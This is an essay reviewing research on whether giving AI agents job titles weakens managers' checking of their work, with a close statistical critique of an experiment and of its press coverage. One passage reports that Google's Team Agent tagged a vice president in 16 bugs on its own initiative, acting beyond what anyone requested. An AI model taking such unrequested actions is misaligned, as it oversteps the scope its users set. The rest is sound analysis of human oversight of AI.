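| Situation | Felt share | Error rate | Cost of checking | Value of checking to the manager | Does the manager check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.51 | 10% | $9 | $10.20 | Yes |
| The firm calls the system an employee | 0.42 | 10% | $9 | $8.40 | No |
| The system becomes more accurate | 0.51 | 8% | $9 | $8.16 | No |
| The manager gets busier | 0.51 | 10% | $11 | $10.20 | No |

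In the second row, the label is enough to stop the checking, but so is a modest improvement in the software or a busier month.

Under the same rule, with a felt share of 0.51, the manager checks if the system errs on more than about 8.8% of packets. With a share of 0.42, the cutoff rises to about 10.7%. The label therefore changes the manager's behavior only if the error rate lies between those two figures. The manager would check a system that errs on 20% of packets but not one that errs on 5%, whatever the firm called it.

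The firm bears the whole loss, so it would want the manager to keep checking until the error rate fell to 4.5%. With these numbers, most of the gap between what the firm wants and what the manager does exists even when no one calls the system an employee.

Real managers would not stop checking so abruptly, and someone who accepts 51% of the accountability in a survey may not feel 51% of a $400 loss. But if a firm's named systems make errors on 8% of packets and its other systems on 10%, managers might check the named ones less even if the names had no effect.

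An experiment therefore has to hold the error rate fixed, as Wiles and colleagues did by using identical drafts. They also gave every manager the same 20 minutes, so where the label made a difference, neither the error rate nor workload can explain it.

Managers' beliefs about the error rate are harder to control, and the descriptions in the experiment differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas the AI employee had joined their team six months earlier. Some may have taken those six months as a sign that the drafts would be good. If so, the experiment measured some learned trust along with the effect of the label.

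## The view that treating AI as an agent does no harm, or helps

Some executives and researchers want firms to supervise AI agents much as they would new employees. A finance department might let a new clerk approve only small payments, have a manager check the clerk's work, and raise the limit after a few good months. Supporters of this approach think that calling an agent a colleague or giving it a job title helps managers remember that it acts on its own and needs supervision.

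Another argument is that if people expect machines to be nearly perfect and other people to make mistakes, a manager might trust an AI system called an "invoice tool" more than one called an "employee", and so check it less.

### Supervising an agent like a new hire

Ferrazzi and Smith make the managerial case most directly. They work for a firm that coaches executives on subjects including how people and AI work together. They say people tend to approach an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. People who treat it as a tool give a command and evaluate the output, which works for a narrow job such as reformatting a report but not for an agent with more autonomy. People who treat it as an intern explain the context, check its work closely and gradually hand over more. A firm that treats it as a service provider settles in advance what results it wants and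 which decisions the agent must bring back for approval.

Each approach can go wrong. People may defer to an "expert", assume that a "teammate" knows things about the company that it doesn't, or waste time micromanaging an "intern" that already does the job well. Ferrazzi and Smith therefore want staff to choose the approach that fits the task and the agent's record. They know of Wiles's finding that people catch fewer errors in work from an "AI employee", but they think firms should keep the teammate language and add the standards and oversight that a teammate needs.

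They offer no test of that advice. Apart from Wiles's study, the only experiment they describe took place at Procter & Gamble, where AI helped technical staff think more commercially and commercial staff think more technically. That is evidence about what AI can contribute, but it doesn't show whether people check AI's work. They also quote the head of Rivio.ai, a company that sells procurement agents, who argues that the human role becomes more managerial when agents take on a body of work.

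Better evidence that the word "tool" can mislead comes from Google. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 people on 11 teams that had used Team Agent, an AI system that joins a team's chats and documents under its own account and can act without a request. On one team it tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs on its own initiative. With an ordinary tool, the person who gave the command knows that there is an output to check. Here nobody had given one. Qadri and colleagues argue that calling such a system a tool ignores the initiative it shares with people, and implies that the organization has nothing to rethink. (Some of the paper's authors built Team Agent, although separate researchers ran the interviews and analyzed them.)

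Several interviewees thought the agent should have to earn its freedom. One compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". One team treated the agent like a new hire, keeping it to low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. This is what the managerial case would predict, but it is one team's account, and the team may have chosen the comparison because it was already cautious.

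Singapore's government also wants firms to supervise agents, without recommending job titles. In January 2026 it launched a governance framework for AI agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) summarizes the framework in four steps: limit the agent's powers after assessing the risks, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train the people who use it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which developed the framework, reasons that firms traditionally assign responsibility around fixed workflows and an agent's autonomy can upset those assignments. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, mentions agents that can update a customer database or make a payment. All of this concerns what a system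 can do, so a firm could follow every step while calling the system a tool.

### What carries over from managing people

Limits probably work better on software than on people. A clerk might ignore a spending limit, but the software agent Heath Ledger cannot release money without a sign-off.

Giving an agent feedback is more awkward. One Team Agent user said they had asked the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the user had no idea where or how it had stored the change. The same user compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Staff may also be less willing to teach an agent. Another interviewee said people take time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to bring value.

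Gradually giving an AI system more authority works only if good performance on easy tasks predicts good performance on harder ones. With people, it often does. But Team Agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that one user said is unusual in humans. Heath Ledger's clean record on routine invoices may therefore be weak evidence of how it will handle an unusual one.

Someone must also have checked the work in the record. To be 95% confident that a system makes errors on fewer than 1% of routine invoices, a firm needs to check about 300 in a row without finding an error, because a system with a 1% error rate would process 300 without an error only about 5% of the time. An agent can process 300 invoices much faster than a new clerk, but a person still has to read them. If the vendor then updates the model, the old record may no longer apply.

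Sanctions and reputation don't carry over from human workers to AI systems. Qadri and colleagues point out that accountability at work presumes people who care what others think of them and can feel shame. A defender of the managerial case can reply that permission limits and audits don't depend on the worker caring about anything. Qadri and colleagues also suggest that strict, verifiable chains of control might replace social accountability.

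The reply is good, but it means that firms have to supervise AI agents differently from people. Managers can check only some of a clerk's work partly because the clerk doesn't know which part they will check. If they check one invoice in ten, the clerk has a reason to take care over all of them. Checking one in ten of Heath Ledger's invoices doesn't make the AI system more accurate on the rest unless someone uses the results to fix it. A manager who supervised the system exactly like a human subordinate would probably check it too little.

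Firms can use all of these methods without giving AI a job title. BNY's chief information officer told Ferrazzi and Smith that the bank governs and monitors its digital employees with the rigor it expects across its technology, so even their main example takes its standard from managing software. The title would help only if it made firms more likely to set limits and carry out reviews, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) makes a similar point about performance, that describing AI as a teammate does not establish that the person and the AI will work well together. It cites research in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

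### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The psychological argument draws on two lines of research that seem to contradict each other.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on their application files. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. In the main design, one group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, another saw their own, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

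People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. This was true even of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 610 of whom had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

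Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. They then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off, and could revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

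weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changed their estimate from 143 pounds to 153 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. In a later experiment, professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

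These findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model make a mistake, chose it more often than the human. People trusted the model less after they saw it err.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It found that people tended to prefer AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and did not think the decision needed to be tailored to an individual. Matching invoices to purchase orders probably meets both conditions, so many managers would start out trusting the software.

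People also start out trusting language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a helpful record 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently unhelpful model 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

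In another of the experiments, people followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from humans 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants who had to make their own arguments, so some of the gap may be due to the quality of the models' arguments.

A manager in accounts payable rarely gets feedback that quickly, and algorithm aversion can make people warier of a bad system only if they find out about its errors.

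### Would people trust a "tool" more than an "employee"?

Psychologists call the expectation that machines will be nearly perfect the "perfect automation schema". Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) explain in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* that people expect this of machines but know that humans are fallible, so they trust a machine more at first and lose more trust when it fails. According to *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, people commonly assume this when they have not seen the machine work and have no other information about what it can do.

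If the word "employee" made a manager expect the AI to make mistakes as people do, this could outweigh a drop in how responsible the manager feels. In the example from the previous section, a check costs $9. A manager who feels 51% of the loss and expects a "tool" to be wrong on 8% of packets doesn't think the check is worth it. If the job title lowers the felt share to 42% but raises the expected error rate to 11%, a check is worth $9.24 and the manager reads the invoice. With those shares, the title leads to more checking if it raises the expected error rate by more than about a fifth.

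The benefit might not last beyond the first visible mistake, however. If people forgive colleagues more readily than machines, the manager would then become much more suspicious of an AI described as a "tool" but only slightly more suspicious of one described as an "employee". Giving the AI a job title could therefore improve oversight at first but weaken it after a mistake.

Studies disagree about whether people judge machines this way. A report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) found that people lost more trust in robot partners than in human partners after performance failures, which fits the theory. Rieger and colleagues tested the theory with AI and found nearly the opposite. Their participants assessed loans, simulated X-rays or chemical containers with recommendations from an AI, a simpler decision support system or a human expert. Participants trusted the human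 most in all three experiments (83 points, against 66 for the AI, in the X-ray task), and a mistake did not reduce their trust in the machines more than their trust in the human.

The participants also underestimated the accuracy of the advice. In the X-ray task, the recommendations were right at least 90% of the time, but people put the figure at 77% on average. Low initial expectations of machines may not be the reason. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people may underrate an imperfect system because they expected it to be flawless and so give each error too much weight. But Rieger's participants also underrated advisers that had made no obvious mistakes.

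More recent evidence also offers little support for the idea that people forgive humans more easily than AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), when a human expert with AI support failed, trust in the expert fell while trust in the AI barely changed. However, the researchers did not test whether the two changes differed, and people may have blamed the expert because the failure was the expert's.

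The results may be mixed partly because the studies compared AI with different kinds of humans. Rieger and colleagues described theirs as a subject matter expert, unlike the human partners in earlier studies. The effect of a job title may similarly depend on the job. "Accounts payable intern" might lead a manager to check the work more closely, while "senior payments analyst" might lead the manager to check it less closely.

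It is also unclear how much of this applies to Heath Ledger, since none of these studies gave an AI system a human job title. Managers know that an "AI employee" is software. In the managers' experiment, they did not treat it like a human employee, so they may not expect it to make mistakes as a person would.

### Why distrust is not the same as checking

Lower trust would not by itself show that oversight had improved, because a manager can be skeptical of a memo without verifying anything in it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance.

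If 10 invoices in a batch of 100 are wrong, a manager who dislikes the system and sends back 30 at random will stop about three wrong payments and delay about 27 correct ones. A colleague who picks 30 at random and reads them carefully will also stop about three, but delay none. Counting only the wrong payments stopped would make the two look equally vigilant. One study in the review avoided this problem by mixing false answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz. It measured how well people told the two apart separately from how willing they were to accept answers in general.

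Too much trust can still lead people to miss errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares aids for checking AI answers against a document. Explanations from a language model increased trust and reliance, and people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Another aid, which did not recommend an answer, reduced reliance but tended to reduce it too much.

A defender of the teammate framing might say that relying too little on AI is the bigger problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. In its own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of opportunities. If presenting AI as a teammate gets people to accept more of its good work, a firm might tolerate a few more errors. That seems reasonable for brainstorming, but less so for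 payments, where holding up a correct invoice may waste a few minutes and paying a wrong one may cost hundreds of dollars.

The biggest weakness of the psychological argument is that the view it opposes does not depend on trust. If managers disown the work, as Wiles suspects, they could think poorly of Heath Ledger's memos and still approve them. Defenders therefore need evidence about responsibility, and they can cite *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, people assigned the human in a pair 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. But because the comparison was with a human teammate, it doesn't show how responsibility changes when a firm calls its software a teammate instead of a tool.

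### What the view predicts

| What happens | If the title weakens oversight | If reliability, workload and effort are the cause | If the title is harmless or helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm gives two identical systems the same limits and reviews, but only one has a title | Managers catch fewer errors in the titled system's work | No difference | No difference, or managers catch more in the titled system's work |
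| The system makes a visible mistake | Managers with an "employee" blame the system and still check too little | Managers check more, whatever the name | Managers check more, though perhaps less sharply with an "employee" |
| Staff notice a recurring fault | Fewer of them report it, because it seems to be the system's problem | The name makes no difference | At least as many report it, since the system has a boss to report it to |

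The claim that titles do no harm leads to the same predictions as the claim that reliability and workload are to blame, so an experiment that changes only the label can't distinguish between them. The claim that titles help is easier to test. If titles help, firms that give their agents job titles should set tighter limits and review those agents more often than firms with similar agents that have no titles.

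Ferrazzi and Smith recommend training and rules, so they could fairly object that an experiment that only calls the AI an "employee" gives managers neither. But in the managers' experiment, the harm appeared among people whose firms already list AI agents on their org charts. If having an AI employee taught managers to supervise one, those managers should have been the least affected.

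## An experiment with managers: the same drafts from a tool, an AI employee or a person

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues gave several hundred managers the same faulty documents to review but varied the description of who had drafted them. They have since revised the paper, but the main numbers have barely changed. The best-known result is a drop in review accuracy, which was 16% in the March draft and in the July version that HRD covered, and 17% in a later version. The detailed figures come from the March draft, which they marked as preliminary.

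The 2025 date in that draft is almost certainly a misprint. The study's entry in a public registry of experiments, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the dates as January 9 to 16, 2026.

### What the managers did

The researchers invited all 1,261 managers from their survey to a second session about a week later, and 857 completed it. They dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budget documents. Each manager got five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could, highlighting and flagging problems on screen.

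A random draw decided which description each manager read:

- 261 managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves, using an AI tool.
- 274 read that ALEX-3, their "AI employee", had drafted them. ALEX-3 reported to them and appeared on their department's organization chart.
- 278 read the same about Alex, a human who had recently joined from another company.

In the second description, ALEX-3 has a name, a boss, a place on the chart and six months on the team. It also did the drafting, while the managers in the first group supposedly did their own. Any of these differences could explain why the two groups behave differently, if they do. The human description helps because Alex has all the same features. If Alex's drafts get a normal review and ALEX-3's do not, having somebody else do the drafting cannot be the whole explanation.

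When the researchers later asked managers who had drafted the documents, only 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI-employee group. Confusion like this weakens the contrast between the groups, which tends to make a real effect look smaller.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors. A manager flags 12 passages, and 8 of them really are errors.

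- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8/12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of errors caught: 8/20, or 40%.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.50.

Neither precision nor recall alone is enough to measure how well a manager finds errors. If the documents have 200 lines, a manager who flags every line has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18. A manager who flags one obvious error and stops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 5% and an F1 of about 0.10.

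The invented manager's results are close to those of the real managers in the tool group, whose precision averaged about 0.70, recall 0.41 and F1 0.48. On average, these managers missed nearly six in ten of the planted errors, even though no AI employee was involved.

The accuracy results cover only 713 of the 813 managers, because a manager who flags nothing has no F1 score and about 12% never submitted their reviewed documents. A manager who approved everything without reading it would therefore not lower the average, which matters in a study of oversight. Non-submission was about equally common under all three descriptions, so the missing scores probably do not hide a large effect. F1 is also only indirect evidence of how hard managers looked, because it measures what they found.

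The researchers had two other main measures of oversight. They asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too, once for free and once with a reward or penalty. They also asked managers "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" and had them divide 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organization's leaders and anyone else.

### What the label changed, and for whom

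Across all the managers, the AI-employee label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The label did have effects among managers who had said in the earlier survey that their organization lists AI agents on an organization or workflow chart. These "charting firms" account for 23% of the managers surveyed.

| Outcome | Effect on all managers | Effect in other firms | Effect in charting firms | Tool group's average in charting firms |
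|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | about 0 | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0.44 |
| Asked for a second check when it carried a penalty or reward | +2 points | −3 points | +22 points | 50% |
| Responsibility managers assigned themselves | −1 point | +1 point | −9 points | 51% |
| Responsibility managers assigned the AI system | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points | 19% |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on F1. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so the label could have a small average effect in either direction, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these data.

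In the charting firms, recall fell from 37% to about 30%, which means managers caught 6 of the 20 planted errors instead of 7 or 8. But the managers who thought they had used a tool were already missing 12 or 13. Even if the label caused the whole drop, as Wiles and colleagues think, most of the missed errors got through for other reasons, such as the time limit or the difficulty of the task. This fits the view that workload and the effort of checking weaken oversight, although it doesn't rule out an additional effect from the label.

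The human label did not produce the same pattern. Across all managers, F1 was almost identical whether they thought a tool or a person wrote the drafts. In charting firms, the estimates for the human label went the other way, with F1 about 0.05 higher and requests for a second check about 14 points lower, though both estimates are imprecise. So supervising someone else's work doesn't seem to make managers careless in general.

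Managers' willingness to coach, one of the study's minor questions, may help explain this. When managers thought a human had written the drafts, 92% said they were willing to coach or give feedback to the author, compared with 84% in the tool group. The AI-employee label raised the figure by only 3 points, which could be chance. This fits the idea that managers check a junior's work partly to teach, but the experiment did not test whether the managers who were willing to coach checked more.

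The label also made no clear difference to how confident managers felt about signing off. If they had caught fewer errors because they thought ALEX-3's work was good, they might also have felt more confident. This result is therefore slight evidence against greater trust as the explanation, and slight evidence for Wiles's idea that managers stop seeing the work as their own.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

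If researchers test enough subgroups, they will eventually find one in which a treatment seems to work. The usual protection is to publish the planned comparisons in advance. Bedard registered the study on January 6, three days before the experiment began, and listed five groups of outcomes: error detection, escalation and delegation, confidence in signing off, preferences about governing AI, and attitudes toward adopting it. The public entry lists no subgroups, and perceived accountability isn't among the listed outcomes, though the full analysis plan, which is not public, may include both.

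In the researchers' favor, they asked about charts before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced the answers, and they have a theoretical reason for caring about charts. But this was not their primary planned subgroup comparison, and they looked at many outcomes.

The key test of the subgroup claim is whether the label's effect in charting firms differs from its effect elsewhere, which statisticians call an interaction. For requests for a second check, the difference is 25 points, with a p-value of about 0.004, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in a thousand. For F1 it is −0.084, with a p-value of about 0.03. The p-values for the two responsibility measures are roughly 0.06 and 0.08, which meet only the lenient 10% standard. If the usual 5% threshold is divided by five, one simple way to allow for testing five groups of outcomes, only the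 result for requests for a second check passes.

The subgroup is also small. The standard error of a difference between two equal groups is

standard error = σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of people in each group. In the full sample, Wiles and colleagues report a standard error of 0.019 for the label's effect on F1, with about 238 scored managers per group. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.2. If 23% of the 713 scored managers came from charting firms, there were about 164 of them, or 55 per group. The standard error for comparing two groups of that size is

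0.2 × √(2/55) ≈ 0.038

To count as significant here, an estimate has to be about 0.075, roughly twice its standard error. If the label's true effect were a fall of 0.07, a study this size would detect it only about 45% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would have needed around 130 charting managers per group.

A small study that finds a significant effect therefore tends to exaggerate it, because only the larger estimates are significant. If the true fall were 0.07, the significant estimates would average about 0.10. If it were 0.04, fewer than one study in five would find a significant effect, and those that did would overstate it more than twofold on average. The published figure could easily be too high for this reason, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

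### Why the published effects may be too large

The reported fall of 0.069 is below the 0.075 threshold, but Wiles and colleagues still report it as significant because their model includes managers who thought a human had written the drafts, as well as the tool and AI-employee groups within charting firms. They assume that the human label has the same effect in both kinds of firm, and use this third group to help estimate how managers in charting firms perform without an AI employee.

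Adding the third group makes the estimate more precise, but it also shifts the baseline, most clearly for the responsibility scores. Managers who thought a human had written the drafts assigned essentially no responsibility to an AI system, wherever they worked, so their scores are no help in estimating how much managers in charting firms blame AI when AI is involved. Including them makes the baseline too low and the label's effect look bigger.

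The published averages and coefficients allow a rough estimate of what a direct comparison between the tool and AI-employee groups in charting firms would show:

| Outcome in charting firms | Published effect | Direct comparison, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Asked for a second check | +22 points | +18 to 20 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned themselves | −9 points | −5 points |
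| Responsibility managers assigned the AI system | +8 points | +5 points |

All four effects still have the same direction. The rise in requests for a second check would probably remain significant, but the fall in F1 probably would not. The share of responsibility that managers accepted would fall from 51% to about 46%, instead of the 42% the published effect implies. These are approximations, because the model also adjusts for things like the managers' earlier scores. The researchers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the direct comparison.

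Wiles and colleagues also present a comparison between the AI-employee and human labels as a separate check on their findings, but it adds no new evidence. It is the same model with a different reference group, so its interaction estimates match the original ones to the last digit. The separate estimates for the human label within charting firms are more useful because they could have shown the same effect for a human author but did not.

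### Is it the chart, or something else about these firms?

Chance assigned the labels but not the charts. The experiment could therefore show that the label matters in charting firms without showing that the chart is the reason. Charting firms differ from others in many ways:

| Share of managers | Charting firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a firm with more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
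| Are managers, as opposed to directors or executives | 43% | 30% |
| Use generative AI at least weekly | 85% | 77% |
| Have a boss who encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
| Say leaders present AI as a teammate | 51% | 24% |
| Say leaders present AI as a tool | 76% | 56% |
| Say the organization discourages AI use | 18% | 9% |

To test whether one of these differences explained the pattern, Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis, splitting managers by whether they used AI daily, worked in the technology industry, or worked at a firm with more than 1,000 employees. None of the splits reproduced it. The label did not reduce F1 significantly more among daily users, in technology or in large firms, and it did not significantly increase these managers' requests for a second check.

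At firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label shifted about 6 points of responsibility from the manager to the AI system. The shift nearly disappeared at larger firms, even though they are more likely to put AI agents on their organization charts. Responsibility may shift even when agents aren't on the chart, or the difference by firm size may be another chance result from small groups.

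The checks leave out some of the biggest differences, including seniority and whether leaders call AI a teammate. Accounting for the second would be especially useful, because half the managers in firms that put AI on the org chart hear it called a teammate, compared with a quarter elsewhere. The apparent effect of the chart could therefore come from what leaders say. The researchers already have the data to compare the two.

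Managers at firms with AI agents on the organization chart were more likely to report every form of AI promotion the survey asked about, but they were also twice as likely to say their organization discourages AI (last row of the table). Some large companies may do both. But some people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, and a few of them may have agreed that their company has AI agents on its chart. Such answers wouldn't create a difference between the randomly assigned labels, but they would make it less clear who is in the subgroup.

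Managers whose firms list AI agents on the org chart may also have worked with real agents. When they read about ALEX-3, they may have followed habits from their own workplace, where a similar agent might rarely make mistakes or a colleague might always do a second review. The label would still have changed their behavior, but because of what they had learned about agents, not because a chart made the agent seem responsible. A follow-up could recruit only managers who use AI agents and compare those whose firms list the agents on the org chart with those whose firms don't.

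### Were the requests for a second check needless?

Nearly everyone wanted a second check when asking for one carried no penalty, so the researchers tied the choice to tickets. A manager who asked for a second check gained 3 tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost 3 if they had caught more than half. A manager who did not ask kept the tickets they had.

Let p be the chance, in the manager's own estimation, that they caught fewer than half. Asking is then worth, on average:

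3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tickets

The expected gain from asking is positive whenever p is above one half. A manager who is 70% sure of having missed most of the errors expects to gain 1.2 tickets. Asking is therefore a bet that one's own review missed most of the errors, and a good manager should take it after reviewing badly.

Most of these managers had reviewed the drafts poorly. In charting firms, average recall was 37% in the tool group and about 30% in the AI-employee group. Asking was therefore probably the right choice for a large majority, but only half the tool group asked.

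Wiles and colleagues also scored each manager's decision about whether to ask for help, counting it as correct if they asked after catching fewer than half the errors or declined after catching more. In charting firms, the AI-employee label raised the share who chose correctly by about 17 percentage points, from roughly 51%, and the interaction is significant at the 5% level. By the experiment's own standard, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts reviewed them worse but were better at deciding whether to ask for help.

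Some of the improvement probably came from managers asking for help more often when asking was usually the right choice, so it doesn't necessarily mean they judged their own performance better. Suppose 70% of a group caught fewer than half the errors and therefore should ask for help, but people asked at random. If the share who asked rose from 50% to 72%, the share who chose correctly would rise from 50% to 59%, even though no one had become better at judging their own performance. The label also didn't make managers' requests match their own assessments of how they had done more closely.

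O'Donnell writes that managers defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time by passing questionable work up for review instead of trusting their own corrections. But a manager who has just missed 70% of the errors shouldn't trust their own corrections. Although a proper first review would have taken the firm less time than adding a second reviewer, the firm needs a second review once the first has gone badly.

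The 22-point rise may also not carry over to an office. The experiment paid people to admit that they had done poorly. A finance manager who tells a colleague "I probably missed most of the mistakes in this" gets no such payment and may gain a reputation for careless work.

### What the coverage left out

A study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an "employee", according to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and others. The summary also reports that individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points and the AI's share rose by 8.

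Those last two numbers match the March draft's results for charting firms. For all managers, the changes were about 1 and 3 points, so the 18% almost certainly comes from charting firms too. The draft's figure is 16%, perhaps because it measures the fall in F1, which also reflects false alarms, while the 18% counts errors caught. Recall in charting firms fell by about 19% in the draft, so a slightly different version of the analysis could easily give 18%.

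More than 1,200 managers took the survey. Of those, 813 were in the analysis and 713 had an accuracy score. The 18% figure describes reviews by only two groups of charting managers, about 110 people in total.

O'Donnell, Rogelberg and Confluence (2026), a newsletter about generative AI and corporate communication, all report the drop in error-catching without mentioning the subgroup of managers whose firms put AI agents on their org charts. O'Donnell tells readers that if they are like the managers in the study, treating an AI as a coworker would make them do a worse job. But for the roughly three-quarters of managers whose firms don't do this, the best estimate is a tiny improvement in error-catching that could easily be chance.

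Two other accounts are more accurate. HRD reports that the label barely affected most managers and that the drop occurred in charting firms. Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, also explains this, but describes the result as a 16% fall in "monitoring intensity", which the experiment did not measure. HRD's statement that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny doesn't match the March draft, in which managers as a whole reviewed a tool's drafts as accurately as a person's.

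The coverage is least accurate on attitudes. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on job insecurity. About 21% of the tool group were worried about their jobs, and the AI-employee group differed by less than a percentage point. Yet Rogelberg writes that participants who reviewed an AI employee's work reported 7% more concern about losing their roles and 10% less trust in how their organization would use AI. Kropp and colleagues themselves write that their randomized experiment found that humanizing AI can erode professional identity and trust.

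The draft connects AI employees with job worries and lower trust only in the survey that managers took before the experiment. Managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate or employee were more likely to report both. This correlation has plausible explanations other than the label. A company that talks about AI employees may also be cutting staff, which would give people good reason to worry whatever the software is called. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) is more careful, reporting that managers were 13% more likely to feel unsure of their professional identity "when leadership framed AI as people". But it puts this figure next to the experiment's 18%, so a reader could easily think the label caused both.

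Kropp and colleagues point out that the label did not make people more eager to adopt AI, although firms use it partly for that purpose. The draft supports this, but about 89% of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for an increase. The label did clearly raise the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58% to 69%, which the news reports don't mention.

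The researchers changed a paragraph that managers read before a 20-minute task. They didn't add AI agents to a real firm's org chart or remove them, so the study can't establish Confluence's conclusion that leaders should "leave the org charts alone". In a direct test, a company would list its AI agents on the org chart in some departments, chosen at random, and not in others, then count the errors that get through in each.

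## Whether people check less behind any reliable partner

The managers' experiment changed the label on a set of drafts and kept the drafts the same. Psychologists who study inspection have usually instead given people a partner, human or machine, that has already checked the work and is nearly always right, and told them little about what the partner is. If people check less carefully behind any such partner, that alone could explain why a firm's managers have stopped reading invoices, whether or not the AI has a job title.

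### Circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other worked after Panda, an industrial robot arm that held a webcam over the boards and supposedly marked the defects in red before passing the pictures on. (Panda inspected nothing. The researchers had prepared the marks.)

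The pictures came in four blocks, each with 24 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last, so it marked 91 of 96 overall, or about 95%. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, missing about 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.3, missing 34%.

The students with the robot did not appear to make less effort than the others. Each picture of a board was blurry except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board a student uncovered and how long it took. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and sped up from around 19 seconds per picture to around 11. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. The students' own ratings did not differ significantly either, and both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible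 for the task.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students kept moving the mouse as before but took in less of what it uncovered. They compare this to an earlier study in which pilots scanned the autopilot's mode display but failed to notice that the mode was wrong. If this conclusion is right, a firm that logs how long a manager keeps an invoice open will learn little about whether the manager is paying attention.

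But nobody measured attention directly, and the evidence that effort stayed the same is weaker than it looks. The tests on time and area exclude the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. The researchers also chose a sample size meant to detect large differences between the groups, so they could have missed a modest drop in effort.

The difference in detection is not very secure either. The reported test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 if a difference in either direction counts. The published figure of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the researchers made the prediction in advance, but I would want a larger study to find the same thing. They also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one of them about working with a robot, so the students who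 signed up for each may have differed from the start.

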